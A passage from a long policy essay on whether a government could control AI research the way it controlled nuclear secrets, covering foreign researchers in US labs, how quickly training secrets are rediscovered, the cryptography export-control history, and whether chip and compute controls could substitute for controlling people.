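Some scientists remained out of reach, including Hahn and the physicist Werner Heisenberg in Germany and a capable group in the Soviet Union. But the Allies had most of the leading people and far more industry than Germany could spare. An American programme today would start with a smaller share of the world's researchers and could not count on a war to drive more of them to the United States.

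### Foreign nationals in American laboratories

The leading American companies' figures for how many of their researchers are foreign nationals are not public, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The usual substitute is a 2023 finding by CSET, the Georgetown centre, that 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. But that figure includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans who studied abroad.

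Evidence about particular teams varies. The 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its superintelligence laboratory in June 2025 were all immigrants, and seven were born in China, as Metz and Tan (2025) reported in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. These were star recruits, so they may not resemble the rest of the staff. Only 15% of the people who worked on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, had a degree from a Chinese university, according to an analysis by The Economist cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026) ("Washington Post: six in ten of the world's AI elite come from China, and so do the strongest papers").

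Citizenship is easier to measure among students. According to the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report*, non-citizens earned 59% of the doctorates in AI-relevant subjects at American universities in 2022. Those subjects include much of engineering, and some graduates later leave or become citizens. The share is much lower in the workforce as a whole, where EIG, an economic policy group in Washington, estimates that holders of the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, make up 4.3%. This estimate leaves out permanent residents and people on other visas, but the gap is large enough to suggest that America relies on foreigners most heavily for its most highly trained researchers.

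A wartime-style programme would have trouble employing foreign researchers, because the United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens. It could exclude them, make exceptions as it did for Fermi, or offer them citizenship. US export law already treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. According to Just Security, some exceptions cover nationals of partner countries, but employers must apply for a separate licence for each Chinese national.

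In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order covered the company's many foreign employees, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. The company could not sort its customers by nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation.

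The episode shows how quickly a government can reach a company's researchers through their employer. It is weaker evidence that the company needed its foreign staff, because losing every customer was reason enough to negotiate.

Excluded researchers might go elsewhere, though past pressure drove out relatively few. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked 100 leading researchers who had earned their first degrees in China and were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones, despite visa restrictions and a series of prosecutions of Chinese scientists. Exclusion might drive out more, because those who stayed could still do the work they had come for. Even a few departures can matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot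 AI, the company behind the Kimi models.

### Allied countries

America's allies have many researchers but few frontier companies. Germany, Britain, Canada and France together have about 133,000 of the authors and inventors in Zeki's data, while Europe produced two of the notable models of 2025. Some of Europe's best researchers work for American firms, above all at Google DeepMind in London. The American government could give orders to Google, but only the British government could make it a crime for a researcher in London to publish or resign.

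An American programme would therefore need allied governments to impose similar rules on their universities and companies. Those governments might agree in return for a share in the results, as Britain did in 1943. If the United States shut them out, they might build their own models. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, which tested its own bomb six years later. South Korea already seems inclined towards independence in AI. It produced five notable models in 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment found that 77% of the NeurIPS authors who had studied there as undergraduates also worked there.

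### China

China now has a full research community of its own, from undergraduate teaching to frontier companies. In the Carnegie Endowment study, 69% of authors with a Chinese first degree worked in China, up from 57% in 2022. The supply of new researchers is also growing. China awarded 65% more science and engineering doctorates than the United States in 2018 and 99% more in 2022, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. The Council thought American graduates were probably better on average, because far more of them became top AI researchers.

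Chinese companies do not need staff with American training. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, examined the careers of the 356 people credited on the seven main papers of DeepSeek, the company behind R1. More than half had never worked or studied at an institution outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States had gone home, and the length of their stay was a poor predictor of whether they returned.

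American law cannot vet researchers in China, stop them publishing or keep them in their jobs. The Chinese government can do all three, and it already restricts some researchers' travel. The United States can, however, recruit them. For every NeurIPS author with an American first degree who works in China, 30 with a Chinese first degree work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. A programme that excluded Chinese nationals would give up this advantage, and some of the people it turned away would strengthen China's research community, the only one it could not control.

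### Control through employers

At home, a government could give its orders to a few companies instead of finding half a million people one by one. The companies know who works on each model and can cut off a person's access the same day. That would cover most frontier staff in the United States, and China could do much the same with its own companies. But these orders would not reach the rest of the field, and an employer's authority largely ends when someone resigns. To control researchers at universities or new companies, the state would need a law like the born-secret rule, which applies to individuals wherever they work. It would then have to enforce that law across a field in which most people have no connection with a frontier company and most live abroad.

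## Open knowledge, rediscovery and the cryptography precedent

Such a law would also come late, because much of what a government might want to classify is already published. The companies keep some recent training methods secret, but classifying those makes sense only if outsiders cannot quickly work them out. The American government faced a similar problem in cryptography, the mathematics of codes and ciphers, where it tried for more than twenty years to restrict what researchers could publish and export.

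### What is public and what is not

Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and the scaling laws are public too. These formulas predict how good a model will be from its size and the amount of data it learns from, so that a company can plan an expensive training run from cheap ones. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

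L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in its weights), and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. The error falls as either N or D grows, but never below 1.69. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a company with a fixed amount of compute can work out how to divide it between a bigger model and more data. DeepMind found that the best ratio was about twenty tokens per parameter, and used it to build a model that beat one four times the size trained with about the same compute. Anyone who read the paper could use these findings without paying for the 400 training runs behind them.

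Some companies have published almost everything except the data. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models listed the causes of 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training. Many companies also release the weights. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, has more than 200,000 text-generating models, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026). In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. Even if a government stopped new releases, it could not recall the copies people already have.

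The leading American companies stopped publishing their methods in full around 2023. In its GPT-4 report that March, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Since then the companies have said little about how they choose and generate training data, or how they train models to reason and act as agents. These algorithmic secrets are the part of the field a government could still classify.

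### How long a secret lasts

The clearest measurement comes from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. OpenAI released a preview of the first well-known one, o1, on 12 September 2024. The company disclosed that o1 did better the longer it thought and that it was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. OpenAI did not publish the method, and it hid o1's full reasoning from users.

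DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI's o1 appeared. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1, it released R1 with its weights and a description of the training. R1 scored 79.8% on problems from an American school mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

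One of the main ingredients had been public all along. DeepSeek trained R1 with a method it had published in February 2024, seven months before o1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program gives each a reward, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method then scores each answer against the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

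Here r is the answer's own reward. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers with a positive A and less likely to produce answers with a negative A. The hard part was discovering that this simple procedure, with a strong enough model and enough compute, would teach the model to check its work and try another approach when stuck.

R1 came four months after OpenAI's announcement, which made it public that the approach worked. The secret was older, since press reports of a related project at OpenAI date from November 2023, fourteen months before R1. So a secret may last much longer when nobody outside knows there is anything to find, as with the bomb before Hiroshima. A company can hardly avoid revealing what its product can do if it wants to sell it, but a state programme that kept its models for its own use could hide their capabilities for longer.

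The gap between open-weight and closed models is a rougher measure because it reflects differences in compute and data as well as in methods. *Beyond the Binary* reports that in 2024 Epoch AI put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and expected it to close rapidly. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a study of how investors responded to Chinese releases, judged that the gap was still narrow in October 2026 and that closed models were not visibly pulling away.

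A direct comparison that month had a similar result. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested open-weight and closed models on a security benchmark that includes writing queries and rules. The best open-weight model and the best closed one were within 0.04 of each other on every measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, and neither kind led on all of them. The typical closed model was still better than the typical open-weight one on four of the five measures. This is a single benchmark, and the comparison excludes unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models that have made mathematical discoveries, so the leading companies are probably further ahead than their public models suggest.

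### When secrecy over research works

Secrecy can slow a rival's research under three conditions. The secret must have no easy substitute. The authorities must be able to recognise dangerous information. And the facilities needed to use that information must be scarce, so that secrecy has to delay only the few rivals who could act on it. Nuclear weapons met all three conditions fairly well. AI may come closest to meeting the third, since frontier models need so many specialised chips.

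AI does poorly on the first condition. A machine learning team with a worse method can often get the same result by using more compute, whereas a nuclear designer who did not know how to compress plutonium evenly could not make up for it by using a great deal more plutonium. Aschenbrenner estimates that the leading companies' secrets are worth at least a tenfold increase in compute. A rival with that much more compute would not need the secrets, although one that was already short of chips might need them badly.

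There is also often more than one way to reach the same result. DeepSeek reported that it had tried rewarding each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible answers, without much success, before the simpler method worked. OpenAI has never fully described its own method, so outsiders cannot tell how similar the two are. All this evidence is biased, however, because outsiders learn of a secret mostly when someone rediscovers it, and a company may have others that nobody has matched.

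Recognising dangerous information is harder still. A nuclear censor could look for particular things, such as the critical mass of plutonium or the design of a separation plant. Even so, in 1940 two Berkeley physicists published a step towards plutonium without seeing its importance. A censor of machine learning would have had to stop the transformer paper, which was mostly about translating English into German and French. The training method behind R1 first appeared in a paper on solving mathematics problems. The importance of both methods became clear only after other people had used them on a much larger scale.

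The staff of a frontier company are in a better position because they know which changes improved their last model and by how much, and they already decide what to keep from competitors. A government could classify everything learned in training runs above a certain size, without judging each idea. That would protect the results of the largest experiments, but not discoveries that people make on small models elsewhere.

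### Andreessen's account of a White House meeting

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run one of America's largest venture capital firms, say a Biden administration official told them the government could classify the mathematics of AI. They seem to have first made the claim in a July 2024 episode of their podcast, in which they endorsed Donald Trump. Fortune (2024) reported that the investors had argued at the White House that regulating AI as a technology might mean banning some kinds of higher mathematics. According to Andreessen, the official replied, "we classified whole entire areas of physics in the nuclear era", and added that the research vanished and that the government could do the same to any area of mathematics it thought was leading in a bad direction. Andreessen objected that linear algebra might become a state secret. That December, he discussed Biden, technology and AI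 at length with Bari Weiss in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*.

Horowitz remembers a shorter exchange. In *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), he says he told the official, whom he does not name, that restricting models meant outlawing some maths, or outlawing doing too much of it. The official answered "Yes, we can do that", and said the government had done it to nuclear physics in the 1940s and some of it was still classified. Both versions include the comparison with physics, but only Andreessen's, which he presented as verbatim, includes a threat to end whole lines of research.

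The published responses mostly address another of Andreessen's claims, that the administration wanted only two or three large AI companies, under close government control. Ezra Klein put this to Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025). Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once and recalled him raising concerns about start-ups, but was not sure whether it was the same conversation. He pointed to the administration's record of supporting competition, including a section of its executive order on AI. He also described a July 2024 government report that found no evidence yet to justify restricting open weights. Sam Altman, who had been in meetings between the administration and the AI companies, said he did not think the claim was true and had never heard anything like it, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk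 feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*.

Neither man addressed the remark about classification, so the evidence for it is the word of two investors who were campaigning against the administration. The investors may also have described a forecast as a plan. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes them complaining on the podcast that officials thought only a few companies would be able to field big models. Buchanan similarly told Klein that the cost of scaling pushed the industry towards big companies, though he said the administration had worked against this.

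If an official did say it, the official got the history wrong. Restricted Data never covered all of nuclear physics, and in the 1950s the government released much of what it knew about reactors. Physicists kept publishing nuclear physics throughout the Cold War. Horowitz's own objection is that classification did not stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, including the details of the trigger. That is partly fair, but Soviet spies got those details from inside the project, and failing to stop spies is different from failing to keep mathematics out of journals.

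Andreessen also wrote in March 2024 that restricting AI means restricting "math, software, and chips". At a conference that November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied that anything can be called maths, including the working of a brain (Fortune, 2024). Amodei is right that calling something maths cannot settle whether a government should regulate it. Whether a government could keep a piece of mathematics secret is a practical question, and the American government has tried to do so.

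### Public-key cryptography, found twice

Until the 1970s, universities offered little competition to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, or to its British counterpart, GCHQ. Both agencies had inherited the secrecy of the wartime codebreakers.

Every cipher in use in 1970 required two people to share a secret key before they could write to each other, so armies and banks had to deliver keys by courier. That year James Ellis of GCHQ showed in an internal paper that people could, in principle, communicate secretly without sharing a key first, but he could not find a mathematical function to make this work. Clifford Cocks, a young number theorist who had just joined the agency, found one in 1973. The next year his colleague Malcolm Williamson found another method, which lets two people agree on a secret key in public.

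Small numbers are enough to show how Williamson's method works. Alice and Bob publicly choose a prime number, say 23, and a base, say 5. Alice secretly picks 6, divides 5^6 by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, which is 8. Bob secretly picks 15, does the same with 5^15 and sends her 19. Alice then raises 19 to the power 6, Bob raises 8 to the power 15, and each divides by 23. Both get a remainder of 2, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper who has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19 still needs one of the secret numbers to work out the key. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find one on an ordinary computer.

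GCHQ kept all of this secret and made little use of it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea and the same method Williamson had found. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found essentially Cocks's method, which became known as RSA after their initials. Its security depends on the difficulty of finding two large primes from their product. None of the five knew about the work at GCHQ, which the agency made public only in 1997.

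Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for longer. It attacks a cipher by feeding it pairs of messages with a chosen difference and studying how that difference changes during encryption. IBM's researchers knew of it by 1974, while they were designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher the US government adopted in 1977. They kept it secret at the NSA's request. Academics published the attack around 1990 and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. The cipher's designers had built in that resistance, as Zaaiman (2026) recounts in *When silicon got serious about security*.

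| Secret | Known to insiders | Public | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
| RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Key exchange | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | About 1990 | About 16 years |
| Training method for reasoning models | By September 2024 | January 2025 | At least 4 months |

These are only a few cases, but they suggest that rediscovery depends heavily on how many people are looking. Key distribution was a well-known problem that computer networks had made urgent, and a few capable outsiders solved it within a few years of taking it up. By contrast, hardly anyone outside government was attacking serious ciphers in 1974. Far more people now work on the main problems in machine learning than ever worked on those in cryptography, and many of them have AI to help.

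### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who said he was writing on his own behalf, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers to warn that its conferences might break the law. The United States classed cryptographic equipment and information as munitions, and Meyer argued that presenting a paper to an audience that included foreigners could count as exporting arms. Stanford's lawyers disagreed. At a conference that October, Hellman presented his students' work himself because they had more to lose from a prosecution than he did as a tenured professor.

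In April 1978 the government went further and issued two secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The Act applies even to private inventors who have never had government money. Defence agencies can inspect a patent application and ask the Patent Office to withhold it and forbid the inventor to discuss the invention. An inventor who disobeys faces up to two years in prison. One order went to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device. The other went to a group in Seattle led by Carl Nicolai, who had invented a cheap voice scrambler for radios and telephones.

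Davida and his university protested publicly, and the government lifted his order within about two months. The order against Nicolai's group stayed in force until October. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, called the Davida order a mistake but defended the Nicolai order as a well-meant attempt to hold the line. Like the "born secret" rule for nuclear data, these orders applied to people who had never seen a classified document. But they applied only to those who sought a patent, and an academic who just mailed a paper to colleagues submitted nothing for the government to inspect.

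Inman then tried persuasion. After he warned that open research could harm national security, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a group of academics and officials to look for a compromise. In 1981 the group recommended that authors send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which the author could refuse. One member, Davida, dissented. Some authors sent in their papers, and the agency seldom asked for changes. The scheme closely resembled Breit's committee of 1940, but the scientists of 1940 believed that Germany might be building a bomb and had proposed the secrecy themselves. Most of the cryptographers in 1981 thought that banks and private citizens needed good ciphers.

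The government also learned that it had little control over foreign researchers. In 1986 Shamir, who had moved to the Weizmann Institute in Israel, applied with two colleagues for an American patent on a way to prove one's identity without revealing any secret. Early the next year the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order at the Army's request and told the three to warn everyone who knew of the work, but they had already lectured on it in several countries. The order lasted only a few days, and the NSA itself seems to have helped get it withdrawn.

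### Export controls and the courts

Once ciphers were software, the government relied mainly on export licences. In the early 1990s companies could generally sell encryption abroad only with keys of 40 bits or fewer. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. Andreessen encountered this attempt to control mathematics at Netscape, the browser company he co-founded, long before he met Biden's officials. Netscape offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, in France, broke a message encrypted with the 40-bit version in eight days, using about 120 workstations to try the keys.

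The export rules were hardest to defend when they applied to text. The State Department let people export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, with programs printed in it, but in 1994 it refused a licence for a disk containing the same programs. Phil Zimmermann's free email encryption program, PGP, spread abroad over the internet in 1991. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case without charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program as a book, which anyone could legally send abroad.

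Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher called Snuffle with its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him he would need a licence as an arms dealer, so he sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge in California held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment and that the licensing system unlawfully restricted it before publication. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one.

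That opinion is no longer a precedent, because the court withdrew it in September 1999 when it decided to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, the larger panel never decided the case, and a judge dismissed it in 2003 after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules. Zaaiman's summary, that governments lost because the code was "deemed speech", overstates how settled the law is. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000 that source code has First Amendment protection. But it sent the case back to a lower court without striking down the export rules. As with *The Progressive*, the government gave way before a higher court could rule on the limits of its power.

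An order against publishing a training method would therefore face a serious constitutional challenge with an uncertain result. Model weights are less like anything the courts have considered. Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to each other, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. A court could reasonably protect a paper on how to train a model and still allow a ban on releasing the weights.

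Commerce probably did more than the courts to end the controls. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption, and American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. When the US government held an open competition to replace DES, it chose a design by two Belgians. The controls had some success in limiting products, since much of the world used weak versions of American software for most of the 1990s, but they had almost no effect on what researchers knew.

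Commercial interests are more divided in AI than they were in cryptography. Most of the cryptographers wanted to publish, and their customers wanted ciphers that many people had tried and failed to break. The leading AI companies already hide their methods from competitors, so classifying those methods would partly suit them. Universities and companies whose business depends on open-weight models would resist more. The leading companies would probably object too if the rules stopped them from selling a product.

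### December 2026

Cryptography became a state concern again in 2026 because of AI. In July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos Preview model had broken a small version of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that no deployed system uses. According to *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026), the attack recovered working keys in a few hours on one server. A separate team had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack the same scheme with a different mathematical method. If two groups using different models can find weaknesses in the same scheme at about the same time, a government would gain very little by silencing one of them.

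Anthropic's next results went through something like Inman's voluntary review. They concerned lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which underlie the new American standards meant to resist quantum computers. In November the company privately showed its findings to several cryptographers. It also showed drafts to the US government, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*. The secret started to leak within weeks. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that on 26 November *Nature* published a speculative story about a breakthrough, before anyone had released the work, and that rumours spread until the papers came out. The main result was a quantum algorithm that beats known methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. A group of outside experts confirmed that it broke no current standard.

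A more serious discovery became public a few days later. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. The NSA did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). heise online's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, for only tightly defined teams to do such work and to coordinate closely with the agency. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate danger.

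The companies answered on 5 December with a joint statement, which OpenAI published on its website. They had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The findings do not affect the new standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and AFP took the statement to mean that the research continues.

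The statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner and a founder of modern cryptography, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The history of public-key cryptography and the attack on HAWK both support her claim. The December findings support it a little less clearly, because the companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses.

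Her argument is stronger against stopping research than against temporarily withholding results. The companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. If rivals need longer than that to find the same weaknesses, those systems will be safe before an attack exists. Other organisations may take years to switch. Pausing the research would not protect them from a rival who kept going, and it could leave further weaknesses undiscovered.

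The NSA also had an advantage in 2026 that it lacked in 1978. Diffie and Hellman needed hardly any equipment, so the agency would have had to watch every capable mathematician. Much of the new work depends on frontier models, which take a great deal of compute to train, and the agency could approach the two companies that had made the discoveries. Those companies can also limit what their models do for customers. They cannot limit an open-weight model running on someone else's computer, and if such models stay only months behind, the NSA will soon have to approach many more people.

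## Whether controlling compute can replace controlling people

A government could avoid much of this by controlling compute. If only a few organisations have enough chips to build a frontier model, the state can control those chips without withdrawing published methods or removing most researchers from their jobs. Enriched uranium gave governments similar control over the bomb, because the young physicists at Livermore could design a weapon but not make the material for it.

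AI's history gives the comparison some support. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* points out that many of the field's founding ideas date from the 1950s and 1960s, but that researchers lacked the resources to put them into practice. The ideas were public for decades before anyone could do much with them.

### The chip supply chain

Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. Stanford HAI estimates from company revenues and analysts' reports that the world's AI computing capacity was 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, having grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The latest growth figure in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* is 2.6 times a year, which would put the total at around 40 million today.

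Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the capacity that Stanford HAI counted. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and the Chinese company Huawei has a small but growing share. Nvidia designs its chips, but the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them, along with virtually every other leading AI chip. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. The chips also need a special kind of fast memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

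Because so few factories make these chips, governments could track new chips from the start. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute judges that this would be considerably easier than finding chips already sold. Smuggled chips leave few records, and a state that expected a ban might stockpile chips beforehand. But a new way of making chips would probably take decades to mature, so nobody could quickly do without the existing factories.

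The United States has less control over the chip supply chain than it had over uranium. In 1945 it owned the separation plants and shared control of most high-grade ore with Britain. Today most of the key factories are abroad. American officials can pressure TSMC and ASML, but they need the Taiwanese and Dutch governments to cooperate.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together probably used less than half. A state that took over all five would therefore have left most of the world's AI chips under others' control. Their combined share is probably rising, since OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year while the world's was tripling.

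### How chips differ from uranium

Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to about 5%, which is too little for a bomb, so an inspector can tell the two materials apart by measuring them. Chips can't be separated this way, because the ones Instagram uses to select what people see could also train a language model. Others are used to run open-weight models, generate images or do research in biology and robotics. Barnett hopes that monitoring devices could distinguish training a model from running one without exposing what the customer is doing, but accepts that someone might find ways to fool them. As a last resort, governments could unplug the chips and let foreign inspectors check, but this would also stop all the ordinary work the chips were doing.

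A customer can use chips without possessing them. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Chinese companies rent some of theirs outside China. Renting makes it easier to get round a ban on selling chips, since the user may be in another country. It also gives the state a power it never had over uranium it had handed over, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer at once.

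The greatest difficulty is that controls on chips work much less well once a dangerous model has been trained. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary disk. Every new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing.

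AI chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because they go out of date within several years, while uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions of years. A government that controlled all new chip production would gradually gain control of most of the world's useful compute, even if it never found the chips that smugglers had hidden.

### A requirement that falls every year

A bomb needs a minimum amount of fissionable material. Designers can reduce that amount by compressing the material harder, but not by a large factor every year. By contrast, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability had fallen about sixfold a year. Epoch AI explains that the method puts models on a common scale of capability, then separates gains due to more training compute from gains due to better software.

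At that rate, the compute needed after t years for a capability that takes 10^26 operations today is:

C = 10^26 / 6^t

The table also converts these numbers into chips. The conversion assumes that an H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and that a training run uses 40% of this and lasts three months.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed for three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
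| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |

A cluster of 32,000 chips is a large industrial site with its own power supply, and a government could hope to know about every one in the world. Nineteen ordinary servers would hold 150 chips and fit in one room. The 17.1 million H100-equivalents of 2025 could make up about 530 clusters of the larger size or about 115,000 of the smaller. To keep the same capability out of reach for three years, inspectors would have to go from monitoring the largest users of electricity to monitoring rooms in office buildings.

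The sixfold figure is uncertain, and Barnett cites estimates from three to sixty times a year. At threefold, the same capability would need about 1,200 chips after three years. The highest figure comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which measures how fast the compute needed to match an earlier model's abilities falls. In the comments, its author accepts that this rate is partly an illusion, because developers tune later models to the tests and some test questions end up in the training data. Sixtyfold gains for three years would reduce the requirement to one H100 running for two weeks, which is hard to believe. But even at the lowest estimate, a fixed limit on compute would become less effective quite quickly.

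Meanwhile, the best models keep improving. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumed that the compute in the largest training runs would keep growing by 4.6 times a year. Suppose a leading company starts at 10^26 operations and increases its compute at that rate, while its methods become six times as efficient. After a year, its new model will be as good as one that would take 2.8 × 10^27 operations with today's methods. A rival that learns the same methods but still has compute for only 10^26 operations can train a model equivalent to one that would take 6 × 10^26 today. That model will be better than today's best but still behind the leader's by a factor of 4.6 in compute, so the newest capabilities stay scarce even as older ones spread.

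Whether controlling compute is enough depends on what the government wants. If it wants to stay ahead of another country, a large advantage in chips helps for as long as it lasts. If it wants to keep others from gaining a particular ability, such as breaking into hardened computer networks, the advantage only delays the spread of that ability.

The delay may not be long, because even a large advantage in compute seems to give a lead of only about a year. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the leading American companies have about sixteen times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports that this advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months. Measured by released models, the lead has averaged about seven months, and the institute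 thinks Chinese companies make up most of the difference by training on the outputs of American models. The lead is probably a couple of months longer if unreleased models are counted.

### Kaplan's disclosure

Leading companies may not need ever larger training runs to stay ahead. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had usually overestimated this figure. He wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years.

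Jared Kaplan went further, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves and reveals three very strong internal models"). He thinks that as research becomes more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 operations, the threshold that California and New York laws use to decide which models count as frontier models. Since June, Anthropic has wanted the threshold lowered to 10^25, according to remarks by its co-founder Sam McCandlish reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* ("Anthropic says most Claude models this year took under 10²⁶ operations to train"). He said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the company's request more credible.

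*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post, called this really bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov reasonably replied that "most" allows for exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. He guessed that a model as good as Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations with the newest methods, but outsiders' guesses about Anthropic's compute have just turned out to be poor.

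Kaplan also wrote that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though the final training run may use little of it. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy 32,000 H100s for three months, about 3% of the million or more that Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Much of the rest serves customers, but Anthropic also needs chips to try out ideas, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. The final run is a small part of the process, much as designing the bomb at Los Alamos was a small part of the cost of building it. A limit on single runs would not restrict the other work.

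### Whether new algorithms need large experiments

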